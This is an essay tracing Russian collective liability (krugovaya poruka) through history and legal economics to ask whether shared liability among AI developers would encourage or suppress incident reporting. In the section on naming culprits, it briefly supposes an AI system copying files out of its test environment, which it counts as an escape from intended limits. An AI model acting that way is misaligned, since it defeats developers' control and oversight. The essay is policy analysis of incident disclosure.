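# Krugovaya poruka and AI incident reports: whether punishing developers as a group would expose or hide safety failures

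## Joint responsibility in the Russian village, and how it came to mean cover-up

Krugovaya poruka, literally "circular surety", was the Russian system under which a village was collectively responsible for its members' taxes, recruits and offences. Princes, tsars and tax officials relied on forms of it from the Middle Ages until the first years of the twentieth century. In modern Russian, the phrase now means mutual cover-up, in which people keep silent to shield each other from outsiders.

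Several recent proposals would make companies that develop artificial intelligence pay for each other's failures. Such a rule could expose safety failures, because every company would have a reason to watch the others, or hide them, because every company would have a reason to keep the others' secrets. The history of the phrase "krugovaya poruka" suggests that companies would hide failures, but the history of the Russian village is much less clear-cut.

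Krugovaya poruka was a group sanction, a penalty that falls on all members of a group because of what one of them did, as when a teacher keeps a whole class after school because one pupil broke a window. It also resembled joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one liable party, who may then recover the others' shares from them. If two factories poison a well and one is bankrupt, the well's owner can collect everything from the other. Under krugovaya poruka, the solvent likewise paid for the insolvent, but the treasury's claim was against the village as a whole, and the villagers settled among themselves who would cover the shortfall.

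### How a village answered for its members

The historian Kirillov explains in *Воплощение столыпинских реформ в Сибири* ("Carrying out the Stolypin reforms in Siberia") that the treasury's provincial office set one sum for the entire village instead of taxing each household. While the poll tax lasted, the sum depended on the number of registered "souls", and afterwards on how much land the village used. The village assembly then divided the sum among households as it saw fit. Officials did not mind if it took more from one household than another, because if a household's share was too high for it to pay, they collected the arrears from the whole village.

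Suppose a village of twenty equal households owes the treasury 200 roubles, and the assembly assigns ten roubles to each. One household loses its horse and pays nothing. The village still owes the full amount, so the other nineteen households must each pay about 53 kopecks more. Every household therefore has a small financial stake in whether its neighbours' horses are healthy and whether its neighbours drink.

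The village assembly, the skhod, made the split. Hosking, in *Forms of Social Solidarity in Russia and the Soviet Union*, describes it as a meeting of the heads of households, in practice older men. They decided by consensus and elected an elder, the starosta, who dealt with the authorities. Few men wanted the job, since it put the holder between his neighbours and the tax collector. From the seventeenth century onwards, the assembly in many regions also redistributed the village's land from time to time, adjusting each family's land and share of the tax to changes in its size.

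Army recruitment worked on the same principle. If a recruit deserted or proved unfit, the village had to send a young man from another household in his place, according to Hosking's 2008 essay *The problem of power in Russia*, published by Engelsberg Ideas.

Third, villagers were jointly responsible for preventing crime, catching criminals and settling quarrels. A court of respected older villagers, chaired by the elder, heard both criminal charges and civil disputes. According to Hosking, the judges tried to reach outcomes that did the least damage to the village's economic life. That aim was understandable, because a man in prison paid no tax, but it also gave the judges a reason to deal with crimes quietly.

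### From the blood fine to the reform of 1903

The word poruka on its own meant one person standing guarantee for another. Kuzuoğlu (2023), in *Rus Hukukunda Müşterek Sorumluluk*, a Turkish history of the institution up to the sixteenth century, finds it in birch-bark letters from Novgorod written in the early 1100s. It also appears in a 1229 treaty between Smolensk and German merchants, under which a Russian merchant accused of a crime in Riga or on Gotland was imprisoned in chains unless he could produce a surety.

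The communal version appears, without the name, in the *Russkaya Pravda*, the first written law code of Kyivan Rus. Its expanded text made the local community, the verv, liable for a killing on its land. The fine was steep, but the community could pay it over several years. According to Kuzuoğlu, handing over the killer usually released the community from liability, with an important exception for killings in a quarrel. This rule matters most for the question of whether joint responsibility encouraged hiding.

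| Situation | What the community owed |
|---|---|
| Nobody finds the killer of a prince's man | 80 grivnas |
| Nobody finds the killer of an ordinary free man | 40 grivnas |
| A member kills in an open quarrel, and his identity is known | A share of the fine, alongside the killer |
| A member kills without provocation | Nothing; the prince takes the killer, his wife and his children, and seizes his property |
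| Nobody can identify the body | Nothing |
| A thief's trail leads into the community's land, and the members follow it until it leaves | Nothing |
| The members refuse to follow the trail, or obstruct the officials | A collective fine |

Under a further article, which looks much like an insurance clause, a member who had not contributed to earlier collective fines had to pay his own fine alone.

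So the code punished a community for failing to produce a culprit, and let it off when it cooperated. A community that had a corpse but no suspect could therefore only lose by reporting the death.

A charter that Grand Prince Vasily Dmitriyevich issued in 1397 for the Dvina region in the north still offered much the same choice between finding the killer and paying. The princes of Kyiv also taxed communities as units and expected solvent households to cover the others. In Muscovy, officials began putting personal guarantees in writing in the late fifteenth century. In a bond of 1474, the nobleman Ivan Vorontsov promised to pay the grand prince 250 roubles if Prince Daniil Kholmsky deserted his service, and seven further bonds brought the total to 2,000 roubles. Kuzuoğlu describes the result, by the sixteenth century, as a terrible net that bound every layer of society together, at a time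 when western European states were giving up such practices.

Peter the Great's government began to collect the poll tax in 1724. It charged a set amount for each registered male, and the village had to pay for everyone on the register. Until officials took a new count, the remaining villagers paid for those who had died or run away.

Emancipation in 1861 freed the serfs from their landlords, but the emancipation law kept the commune and made its assembly responsible for dividing all state taxes and for preventing and recovering arrears. The law also let villagers remove a member who was a bad risk. By a two-thirds vote, the assembly could expel a "vicious" member and put him at the disposal of the government, which could mean exile to Siberia. Leaving voluntarily was harder, because a peasant had to show that his family owed no arrears and pay his taxes up to the following January.

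Joint responsibility for taxes ended in stages. A statute of 23 June 1899 required assemblies in European Russia to divide the tax by the same criteria for every household, and required tax inspectors to check. A law of 12 March 1903, by the old Russian calendar, abolished joint responsibility for assessed taxes, but only where the 1899 statute was in force. The New Zealand Herald's *Reforms in Russia* (1903), a telegram from St Petersburg, reported the end of collective responsibility for the taxes of "thriftless members". Kirillov shows that the system lasted in Siberia until a decree of 5 October 1906, and that each peasant there became liable for himself alone from 1 January 1907. The government acted partly because settlers arriving from European Russia were already free of joint responsibility, and it seemed wrong to put them back under it.

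### What people hid, and from whom

The oldest evidence of concealment concerns dead bodies. Corrupt local officials found they could plant a body, or pieces of one, on a community's land and collect the fine, and the inhabitants learned to get rid of unexplained bodies as quickly as they could. Kuzuoğlu takes this from the historians Horace Dewey and Ann Kleimola, and adds a story from the life of a sixteenth-century saint, Yakov of Borovichi. The saint's body drifts down the river Msta on a block of ice and stops by a village. The villagers are afraid of being held responsible, so they push the ice back into the current with hooks and ropes. It keeps returning until the saint appears in their dreams and tells them who he is, and they bury him properly.

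The story only works for an audience that recognises the fear, so it is decent evidence that the fear was common, even though a saint's life is not a reliable record of events. It is weaker evidence about the fine itself. The villagers at Borovichi did not know the dead man, so they owed nothing if the old exemption for unidentified bodies still held in their day. They may have feared the official who would come to decide whether they owed anything.

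A community could also protect an offender it knew. Kuzuoğlu points out that the law let the community choose between handing over the culprit and paying, so members who sympathised with him could pay and keep him. This is a deduction from the wording of the code, not a documented case, but it shows a limit of any fixed group fine, since by paying the forty grivnas a community accepted a punishment but could also stay silent about the culprit.

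The nineteenth-century emancipation law provided that if an elder concealed a crime or left it unprosecuted, the landlord could complain to a local official, the peace mediator, who would punish the elder. This suggests that legislators had heard of elders doing so, but it doesn't show how often it happened.

Soviet workplaces are better documented, because historians have studied single towns and factories closely. Hosking draws on Stephen Kotkin's study of Magnitogorsk, a steel city of the 1930s, where people covered for one another's absences, shoddy work and pilfering. Managers often knew, but labour was scarce, so they tolerated lateness, drinking and slack periods to keep their workers. The workers depended on the enterprise for housing, medical care and often food, so they had a reason to work hard enough to meet the plan.

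This mutual dependence gave managers and workers a shared interest in deceiving the planners. Both wanted an undemanding target from Gosplan, the state planning commission. The manager had to negotiate such a target and then make sure the workers could formally meet it. Nobody inside the enterprise cared how they met it or how good the product was. The resemblance to the village is fairly close. In both cases, an outside authority set a total for the whole group, everyone suffered if the group fell short, and the people who knew the group's true capacity were the ones who had to deliver.

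Local party bosses had more to hide. Hosking writes in his essay for Engelsberg Ideas that in the 1930s party secretaries filled the posts beneath them with friends, and together they diverted money to apartments, country houses and cars while most people went short of bread. They hid this from their superiors behind what he calls a "common smoke-screen". Stalin sent the secret police against these networks between 1936 and 1939 but could not get rid of them. Even the extreme fear of the authorities in those years did not end the concealment.

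### Watching, expelling and helping

Joint responsibility also produced a great deal of peer monitoring, in which members of a group observe and try to influence each other's conduct. Heavy drinking, theft or a bad marriage could ruin a household's finances, and its neighbours would have to pay, so villagers watched each other closely and constantly shared what they learned. Hosking quotes a popular saying that wealth offends God, while "poverty is a sin before one's fellow villagers". Villagers suspected the rich too, because they assumed the money had been made dishonestly, in a way that might one day bring trouble on everyone.

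Villagers could know about an offence without reporting it. Information reached an official only if somebody gained from sending it, and the medieval code created such a gain by excusing communities that helped to catch a thief or gave up a killer. A brutal episode from the 1090s, which Kuzuoğlu treats as an extension of krugovaya poruka into war, shows the same incentive. Prince Vasilko, whose enemies had blinded him, took one of Prince David's towns and slaughtered the inhabitants. At a second town he asked the people whether they wished to die for David's sins. They escaped this collective punishment by pressing David to surrender the men behind the blinding.

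Expulsion under the 1861 law worked differently. It allowed a village to remove a member who cost too much, whether or not he had done anything wrong, and the two-thirds rule suggests that legislators worried about abuse. A village might expel a thief or just a nuisance, and the procedure did not oblige the neighbours to disclose other offences that they preferred to forgive.

Denunciation was most common where joint responsibility was loosest. After the revolution many Soviet townspeople lived in communal apartments, with a family in each room and a shared kitchen. Usually at least one resident reported regularly to the security police, and anyone could write an anonymous denunciation. Hosking notes that people did so in the hope of getting more living space or some other privilege. He compares the communal apartment to the village commune, and the writer Svetlana Boym, who grew up in such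 an apartment, speaks of a "symbolic" joint responsibility. "Symbolic" is the right word, because Hosking describes no rule that punished one family for another's crimes. Since informers sought a private reward, often the neighbour's room, their denunciations are poor evidence of what a group sanction does.

Nikita Khrushchev's government later tried to put mutual supervision to official use. It asked workplace collectives to monitor their members, set up "comrades' courts" for minor offences and sent citizens' patrols onto the streets. Hosking argues in the Engelsberg Ideas essay that this transferred surveillance from the police to the group. A collective controlled holiday vouchers, living space and extra food, and it could discipline or push out people who did not fit in. But the collective also decided who did not fit in, and it was likely to include anyone who exposed its own failings.

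Under joint responsibility, villagers also helped each other. They put bread aside for a starving family, brought herbs to the sick and turned out to reap a neighbour's field, a custom they called pomochi. Hosking regards this as self-interest, since a household that went under left its taxes to the rest. But Vasev, in *«Разложить для облегчения бедных»* ("To share to make it easier for the poor"), a legal history from 2021, argues from archival material that communes themselves saw joint responsibility as a way to even out an unjust tax and relieve their poorer members. It also let a peasant with few rights of his own rely on the community's legal standing for protection. The two readings are compatible, and in both, help hid failure, because neighbours who quietly covered a household's arrears kept the tax collector from learning that it had failed.

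### How the phrase changed its meaning

Hosking translates krugovaya poruka as joint responsibility and sees one long tradition running through the village, the factory and the communal flat. He considers its essential features to be collective responsibility and authority exercised through powerful people instead of through laws and institutions. He sees a new form of the old arrangement in the Soviet enterprise, where workers came to depend on the enterprise for everything and the enterprise depended on them to fulfil the plan.

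Alena Ledeneva, who studies informal practices in Russian politics and business, gives krugovaya poruka a much darker meaning. Writing for Montrose Associates (2007), she translates it as "collusion which renders everyone guilty". Her book *How Russia Really Works* has a chapter on it between chapters on compromising material as a political weapon and on shadow barter, and double accounting comes soon after. This grouping suggests that the phrase now has a bad reputation. WCO News' *Flash Info*, a notice in the World Customs Organization's magazine about an encyclopaedia of informal practices, lists it among the social ties that limit what individuals can decide and do.

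The individual's position is reversed between the two glosses. An innocent villager owed money because his neighbour drank, and he might well save himself 53 kopecks by telling an official about the neighbour's hidden cow. In Ledeneva's sense, every member has taken part in the wrongdoing. An accountant who has signed false books for three years cannot report the director without confessing, and the director knows it. Shared guilt keeps the accountant quiet, and it binds people far more strongly than shared debt.

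People who are jointly liable can become accomplices. Once a neighbour helps push a body back into the river, he is guilty of something himself, and the others can expose him. This is a plausible account of how a word for a tax arrangement came to mean a conspiracy, but it is a reconstruction. Soviet party bosses who shared out stolen money had reason to keep quiet about one another whether or not villages had ever been taxed jointly.

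### Did joint responsibility cause the hiding?

The case for blaming krugovaya poruka for later cover-ups rests largely on resemblance. Russian villages had joint responsibility, Soviet and post-Soviet Russians covered for each other, and the same phrase describes both. Other causes are possible, and some of them explain the cover-ups fairly well.

Distrust of the authorities can also lead people to cover for one another. Hosking cites Sheila Fitzpatrick, a historian of Stalin's Soviet Union, who compared Soviet society to a prison, a conscript army, a strict boarding school and a soup kitchen. He adds that prisoners, conscripts and pupils form their own networks and trust each other far more than they trust the authorities. Pupils do this even though most schools do not punish the whole class for every offence. Members of a subordinate group cover for one another under many kinds of rule,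 so joint liability is not necessary for cover-up.

Weak policing is a harder problem for the causal claim, because it could produce both joint responsibility and concealment. In a passage that Kuzuoğlu takes from Ledeneva, the jurist Nechaev explained that a government without enough institutions to supervise the population made the population supervise itself. But where officials are few, outside detection, meaning discovery without a report from a member of the group, is also unlikely, so concealment is easy. Finding joint responsibility and cover-up in the same village would then show only that the state had little presence there. In March 1903 the villages were still paying for their own constables. *Reforms in Russia* (Otago Daily Times, 1903) reported a plan to replace them with police on the government's payroll, which would save the villages 21 million roubles a year and provide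 a more efficient force at half the cost.

Serfdom also makes it harder to tell how much of the villagers' silence came from joint responsibility. Until 1861 the landlord or his steward acted as judge, tax agent and recruiter in many villages, and serfs had reasons to keep quiet in front of him that had nothing to do with their neighbours' taxes.

Some historians also doubt the premise that Russian peasants held collectivist values. Broadstreet's *Revisiting the Russian Rural Commune*, a historian's essay based on the archive of a serf estate, describes how the commune worked behind its official forms. The commune refused peasants' requests for poor relief and turned down many of their petitions to split up large households. A few prosperous families held most of the communal land for the fifty to seventy years that the documents cover. Villagers complained that commune officials kept land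 in reserve to rent out for their own profit and tried to collect extra taxes for themselves. On crown lands, peasants complained about communal administration so often that they helped bring about a reform in the 1830s.

These complaints count against the idea of the sealed village. People under joint responsibility sent many written complaints to outsiders and wanted them to settle village disputes. But they mostly reported misconduct by village officials that had harmed them personally. A peasant who complained that the elder had stolen from him was seeking redress, and his complaint doesn't show whether he would also have reported a cow that the whole village was hiding from the treasury.

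The Broadstreet essay explains the commune as the product of a weak state and weak or absent landlords, who saved money by leaving taxes, conscription, roads and poor relief to the peasants and so never built anything to replace the commune. There is also an older dispute about where joint responsibility came from. The legal historian Vladimirsky-Budanov held that it grew out of the solidarity of kin and neighbours against crime. Kuzuoğlu finds this origin more likely and uses Nechaev's argument to explain why governments kept the practice. Vasev also rejects the standard Russian view that the eighteenth-century state invented it to secure revenue. If they are right, at least some of the solidarity came before the liability, and villagers who protected one another were not doing so only because they faced a fine.

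The nearest thing to a test came when the system ended. In Siberia, joint responsibility for tax ended on 1 January 1907, but the village assemblies went on dividing the tax. While the village paid for defaulters, it gained nothing by assigning tax to people who could not pay, because it had to cover the debt itself. Once each peasant was liable only for himself, the assembly could shift tax onto the sick, the destitute and the missing, and the treasury would bear the loss. Joint responsibility had kept villages honest on this one point. The treasury's office in Tomsk expected widespread fraud and pressed for strict collection, then told St Petersburg that communities often did shift the tax in this way.

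Kirillov went through the office's files and its inspectors' reports and concluded that the shifting never became general. Some peasants did evade the tax office, but most assemblies carried on much as before. However, police and in places soldiers were going from village to village collecting arrears. In Kuznetsk district they took nearly a year's tax in January 1907 alone, and the province as a whole collected 126.9 per cent of its annual assessment. The harvest was also good. Compliance with troops nearby is weak evidence of what peasants would have done otherwise, though Kirillov's explanation, that village habits changed more slowly than the law, is reasonable.

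The same files show a small cover-up by salaried officials who answered to a ministry and were not bound by joint responsibility. The draft of the Tomsk office's report included more than a page on a threatening circular that the governor had sent out at the office's urging. Somebody struck out the passage, and the head of the office wrote "Hardly legal!" in the margin. Kirillov thinks the officials had caused upheaval across the province for nothing and wanted to play down the effect.

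This evidence supports a narrower claim than the modern phrase implies. Joint responsibility gave people a reason to hide particular things, above all a corpse with no known killer, when disclosure would penalize everyone and excuse no one. It also gave them a reason to surrender a culprit when doing so spared the rest. The general habit of protecting one another from officials has too many other sources to blame mostly on the tax system.

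Japan had a similar system, which can serve as a check on the Russian case. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, a lord sent the village headman a demand each year. The village paid as a unit, mostly in crops, and the other residents made up the share of anyone who could not pay. The Meiji government ended this murauke system with its land tax reform of 1873. Admirers' claim that it produced a culture of altruism and mutual respect deserves the same suspicion as the idea of the collectivist Russian peasant. Villages paid in one of two ways. In some, after an initial land survey, the tax followed the crop that the villagers themselves reported. In others, the survey fixed the amount regardless of later harvests, so the villagers kept whatever extra they grew and had good reason to clear new fields. Where the tax followed the reported crop, it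 depended on something that the villagers knew and the lord did not, so the village had a reason to understate its harvest and every household had a reason to back up the false figure. Villages with a fixed bill were also jointly liable, but they gained nothing by lying about that year's harvest.

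## When a group sanction makes members watch each other and when it makes them keep quiet

Some Japanese villages had a reason to lie because their tax bill depended on something only the villagers knew, not because of joint liability itself. The same condition explains much of the disagreement between lawyers and economists about whether group sanctions work.

### The case for punishing people who did nothing wrong

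Daryl Levinson, an American law professor, argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that punishing a group can make sense even without collective guilt, because its members are well placed to identify, watch and control the person responsible. A safety inspector may visit a factory twice a year, but the people at the next bench see a careless worker every day. If they lose their bonus when that worker causes an accident, they have a reason to warn him or ask the foreman to move him, and the state doesn't have to pay them to do it.

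*Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, Dillbary and Miceli's 2023 article on the economics of collective punishment, traces this idea to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Posner was writing about early societies, where people had no separate rooms and everyone knew everyone else's business. Making a whole family pay for a crime turned relatives into informers. It also gave them a reason to control a cousin who was judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages he owed, because they would have to pay instead.

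A bank that lends to poor villagers has much the same problem as a state with few policemen. The bank cannot tell which applicants are reliable or what they do with the money, but their neighbours can. Grameen Bank, the best-known lender of this kind, therefore let villagers apply in small groups in which each member guaranteed the others' loans. The economist Hal Varian used this example in a 1990 model of how one person can be made to monitor another. Conditions were unusually favourable to monitoring because the villagers could leave out anyone they distrusted when they chose their partners, and they could hardly hide a missed repayment from the bank.

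Group punishments that had some other purpose are easily mistaken for delegated policing. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that the theory of delegated policing fits one Athenian practice, the punishment of whole boards of magistrates, whose members could watch their colleagues. In most other cases, the Athenians were trying to directly deter the people they punished, without relying on them to police one another.

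Even where members can police one another, the state might do better to look harder for the culprit. *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) compares group and individual punishment in a formal model where one offender hides in a group of known size. The authority can fine everyone, which is certain to reach the offender but also fines every innocent member. Or it can fine a single suspect, who may be the wrong person, and spend money on detection to improve its chances.

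Suppose one member of a group of five is an offender, and a fine of 100 would deter that person if it were certain. Fining all five takes 400 from innocent people. If the authority instead fines one member at random, the offender has only a one-in-five chance of paying, so the fine has to rise to 500 to deter equally well, and innocent people still lose 400 on average. Miceli and Segerson's result for random punishment is that neither policy is better than the other. But if investigation raises the chance of picking the offender to one half, a fine of 200 is enough, and innocent people lose only 100 on average.

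Miceli and Segerson conclude that individual punishment is better when the aim is deterrence and the authority can choose how much to spend on detection. Group punishment can be better when the aim is to make the penalty fit the crime and detection is poor, a combination they find more typical of ancient societies than of modern ones. So the case for a group sanction is strongest where the authority cannot find things out for itself, which is also where a group can most easily keep a secret.

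### Naming a culprit and revealing an incident

In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case that economists like to discuss, a patient was injured during an operation and could not prove which of the people in the room had caused the injury. The court let the patient collect from several of them jointly. According to Miceli (2013) in *Collective Responsibility*, the reasoning was that the patient lacked evidence only because the staff would not testify against one another, and that people who shelter a guilty colleague are no longer entirely innocent.

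Suppose the harm came to $500 and five people split it equally. A nurse who can prove that the surgeon did it saves $100 by speaking up. The surgeon keeps quiet, because confessing would cost $500 instead of $100. The legal scholar Saul Levmore wondered why the court had not threatened each of them with more than the whole loss. In Miceli's version of the example, each person in the room would owe $600 unless the culprit came forward, so the surgeon would save $100 by confessing. Levmore himself saw the flaw in this threat. If nobody speaks, the court has to take $3,000 from five people, four of whom did nothing, and the surgeon may well guess that it won't go through with it.

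Miceli and Segerson point out that a group under threat also has a reason to hand over somebody, but not necessarily the right person. The five might agree to blame the most junior nurse. Without independent evidence, the authority learns nothing from this and is still punishing someone more or less at random. Miceli and Segerson therefore assume that the authority demands proof along with the name. The chance that members will turn in the offender then makes group punishment more attractive, though individual punishment is still better if detection is accurate enough.

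In all these examples, somebody outside the group already knew that something had gone wrong. The patient had an injury. Under an old English rule that Miceli takes from the jurist William Blackstone, villagers had to pay for a robbery if they failed to catch the robber. The victim knew about the robbery. Silence could protect the culprit but could not hide the harm. A member could shift the penalty onto the culprit by naming him.

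Many safety failures, however, can go unnoticed outside the developer. An AI system might copy files out of its test environment, and the developer's staff might repair the fault before anyone outside knows. This would still be an incident, which is any event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its intended limits. If every developer must pay when the authority learns of an incident, the first person to report one creates a penalty that nobody would otherwise have faced. The developers are then in the same position as the medieval Russian village with a corpse and no suspect.

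### How shared liability can reward silence

In *The Case Against Collective Liability* (2021), J. Shahar Dillbary, a law professor at the University of Alabama, disputes both parts of the usual defence. Dillbary argues that group liability can weaken people's reasons to monitor each other and take precautions. After the harm, it can lead those who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie, or plot with others to lie. The article's examples include surgical teams that are jointly liable for a sponge left inside a patient.

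The weaker precautions come from what economists call dilution. In a civil case the victim can collect only the total harm, so each additional defendant reduces what the others expect to pay. For example, suppose a surgeon can spend 30 on a precaution that removes a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 500. If she is solely liable, the precaution saves her an expected 50, so she takes it. If she shares liability equally with four colleagues, she saves only 10 and doesn't take it. Her colleagues would save a total of 40 if she did, so together they have reason to insist. But each of them would save only 10 and would prefer that another colleague confront her.

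Members can also strike a bargain to keep quiet. In the operating room example, the surgeon saves $400 if nobody talks, and the four innocent colleagues could save $100 each by talking. The surgeon could therefore offer each of them $100 to keep quiet and end up no worse off than after a confession. Money alone then gives nobody a reason to prefer either outcome, so any friendship, fear of reprisal or doubt about whether the court would believe the colleagues is enough to favor silence.

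Dillbary's criticism applies most directly to civil damages. Dillbary and Miceli note that criminal punishment is not divided among a group's members as damages are, because five people sentenced to a year in prison each serve the full year. Adding members therefore does not reduce what each one stands to lose, but it does not make disclosure more attractive either.

### A small model of the decision to report

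The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and none of these works contains it. A group is liable for its members' incidents, and one member learns of an incident unknown to the authority. The member can make an incident report, which means telling the authority or the public, not just other members.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| s | What each member pays if the authority learns of the incident | 100 |
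| q | Probability that the authority learns of it without a report | 0.3 |
| r | Cost of retaliation against a member who reports | 10 |
| d | Fraction of s from which the authority excuses a reporter | 0 |
| k | Extra penalty for a member who knew and hid it, if the authority finds out | 0 |

A member who reports pays the part of the penalty that the authority does not excuse, plus the cost of retaliation. A member who keeps quiet pays the penalty and any extra charge for hiding, but only if the authority finds out anyway. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice only if

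(1 − d)s + r < q(s + k).

With d and k at zero, the condition for reporting becomes s + r < qs. This can never hold, because the probability q cannot exceed 1 and retaliation r is never negative. At the baseline, a member expects to lose 110 by reporting and 30 by staying silent. The result is the same even if the member is innocent of the incident.

Reporting costs (1 − q)s + r more than silence, or 80 at the baseline. A heavier penalty widens the gap, to 710 if s rises to 1,000. Better outside detection narrows it, but even at q = 0.9, reporting costs 110 and silence 90. An authority that wants reports has to use d and k, and the values that would work depend on the rule.

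### Rivals, precautions and leaks

A group sanction can deter competitors that would otherwise inform on each other. Suppose a firm would gain an amount g by exposing a rival's incident, perhaps because it would win over some customers. If only the culprit is liable, the firm loses just the 10 in retaliation, so it reports whenever g is above 10. Under the group sanction, reporting also brings the penalty on the firm itself, so g has to be above 80. A firm that stands to gain 50 would expose the culprit under individual liability but keep quiet under the group sanction.

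Those figures assume that the rival gains only if it exposes the incident itself. If customers would leave the culprit however the news came out, the rival can avoid the trouble of exposing the incident by waiting for the authority to discover it. The thresholds then rise to about 14 and 114.

Suppose that, before anything has gone wrong, a member could pay for an audit that reduces the probability of an incident at another firm by 0.1. If incidents always come out, the audit saves the member 10 on average. If they come out three times in ten (q = 0.3), it saves 3. A member would pay 5 for the audit in the first case but not in the second, although it would prevent the same harm in both. Under purely individual liability, the audit would save the member nothing, because the other firm would bear the whole penalty. Levinson is therefore right that a group sanction creates a reason to watch,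 but that reason weakens as concealment gets easier.

| | Only the culprit pays | All pay, and incidents always come out | All pay, and q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain a rival needs before it will report | Above 10 | Above 10 | Above 80 |
| Value to a member of the precaution at another firm | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Grameen's borrowers guaranteed each other's loans under the conditions in the middle column. They had strong reasons to watch their partners and would have gained almost nothing from secrecy.

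A member who watches the others also needs a way to get a careless firm to change. The member could threaten to report the firm's incidents, but reporting would leave the member 80 worse off than keeping quiet, and the careless firm can work that out. Threats that would hurt only the careless firm are more believable. Other members could refuse to share a service with it or expel it from an industry body, much as Russian villages expelled members who were a bad risk.

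A secret survives only if everyone who knows it stays quiet. If each insider leaks independently with probability 0.1, the secret survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, among five insiders and 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, among twenty. Under the inequality, no insider has a reason to talk, so such leaks have to come from anger, carelessness or conscience. They can still change what the group does. With twenty insiders and a 0.3 chance of outside detection, an incident comes out with probability of about 0.91. The precaution is then worth about 9 to a member instead of 3, though the expected loss is still higher from an official report (110) than from silence (91).

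However, colleagues probably don't decide independently whether to speak up. Twenty engineers who answer to the same manager and own shares in the same company may all keep quiet for the same reason, or all start talking once one of them has.

Dilution also changes these figures. The baseline charges every member the full 100, whatever the size of the group. If five members split a single bill of 100, each pays 20, and the extra cost of reporting falls from 80 to 24. But the precaution at another firm is then worth only 0.6. Splitting the bill therefore makes members less afraid of disclosure but also less interested in prevention.

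### Groups that organise against the authority

Instead of watching each other or keeping quiet, members may fight back. In *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms* (1988), the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn agrees that a collective sanction gives people an incentive to regulate one another's behaviour, but adds that they may put up with the punishment or revolt against whoever imposes it. In his model, the best response depends on the group's size, its internal cohesion and related factors. The sanction is stable only if members prefer compliance to either alternative.

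With the numbers above, members could gain more from revolt than from preventing incidents. Suppose the group has a 0.2 chance of an incident in a given year. At the baseline, each member expects to pay 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6. Halving the chance of an incident saves each member 3, while reducing outside detection from 0.3 to 0.1 saves each member 4. If the two cost the same, a group that can weaken the inspectorate would do that first, which would not improve safety.

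When each firm is liable only for its own incidents, a firm with a good safety record has little reason to pay for a campaign against inspectors, because only careless firms would benefit. Once it has to pay for every firm's incidents, it shares the careless firms' interest in keeping inspectors weak. A campaign to cut the inspectors' powers seems a more serious danger than individual members staying silent, because it is legal and needs no conspiracy.

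Members who depend on one another can punish a colleague who takes risks, but they can just as easily punish one who talks. Computer simulations of a related problem support this caution. In *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, group members receive incentives to contribute to a collective good. Peer influence reinforces those incentives across a broad range of conditions but works against them in some. The outcome depends on the size of the incentives, how far one member's reward comes at another's expense, and how strongly members influence each other. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* shows that incentives to work for the common good can even lead members to enforce norms against doing so. For example, factory workers might bully their fastest colleague because management might raise everyone's quota.

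These simulations concern rewards for contributing, not penalties for a neighbour's offence, so they support Heckathorn only by analogy. But they do give reason to doubt that a close-knit group will use its influence as the authority intended.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality covers a single incident among strangers, but members of an industry deal with each other for years. A firm that keeps quiet about another's incident this year can expect the same favour next year. If reporting ended that arrangement, the reporter would have to add future losses to the 110. Repeated dealings can also help the authority, because members have time to learn which firms are careless and can refuse to work with them.

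This kind of model also leaves out conscience. It follows the economic approach of classical deterrence theory. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) explains that the theory assumes people act in their narrow self-interest, weigh every expected gain and loss, and respond to criminal law only because it threatens punishment. By contrast, *Battle for our Souls* (2023) relies on psychological evidence that people also care about others, respond to social condemnation and make most decisions by intuition. An engineer may report a dangerous fault because it is the right thing to do, without weighing the personal consequences.

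A rough way to include conscience is to measure it by the loss a person would accept to do the right thing. Someone who would accept a loss of 50 reports under individual liability, where speaking means a loss of 10, but keeps quiet under the group sanction, where speaking means losing 80 more than silence would. That person may also feel differently about reporting a culprit than about reporting an incident for which innocent colleagues will be punished.

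Concern for reputation could encourage or discourage reporting. Customers might trust a firm that admits its failures, which would offset part of what it loses by reporting. But they might also lose confidence in the whole industry after one incident, which would give members a reason to hide each other's failures even without a group sanction. The baseline leaves out this second effect, so it probably overestimates how much reporting individual liability would produce.

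The model also assumes that everyone agrees about who knew. But an engineer may have seen an odd log entry without recognizing it as a sign of a failure. If the authority cannot prove that a member knew, the extra penalty k will seldom apply and will do little to encourage reports. If the authority presumes knowledge too readily, it will punish members who had nothing to report. And if it punishes only members who can be shown to have known, some will avoid learning about failures.

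### The same problem inside one company

A company is also a group that can be punished for its members' offences. Under American law, it is generally liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if they disobeyed instructions. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that this rule can discourage a company from looking for those crimes.

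Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate the argument with a securities firm deciding whether to record its brokers' telephone calls. Recording reduces the firm's expected liability by deterring some fraud, but increases it by producing evidence of the fraud that still occurs. Prosecutors can demand a firm's records, and in the case of the investment firm Princeton Newport, the government used the firm's own trading records and taped calls.

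In their numerical example, five employees commit an offence when the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine, F. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. The firm now expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring, so it is worse off even though it has prevented two offences. Raising the fine does not help, because 1.5F is always larger than F. Monitoring reduces the firm's liability only if it lowers the number of offences multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. With detection at 1/2, monitoring would have to leave fewer than two offences.

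Even when monitoring reduces a firm's liability, the firm may do too little of it. Arlen and Kraakman change the example so that monitoring leaves two offences and raises the probability of detection to 1/3. The firm's expected liability falls from F to two thirds of F, so it gains a third of a fine by preventing three offences. If the fine is three times the harm from one offence, a firm that monitors can expect to pay for exactly the harm its employees cause, but it gains only the equivalent of one offence's harm by preventing three. The fine would have to be nine times the harm to give the firm the full benefit. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a fine that high would lead the firm to overspend on prevention and produce too little.

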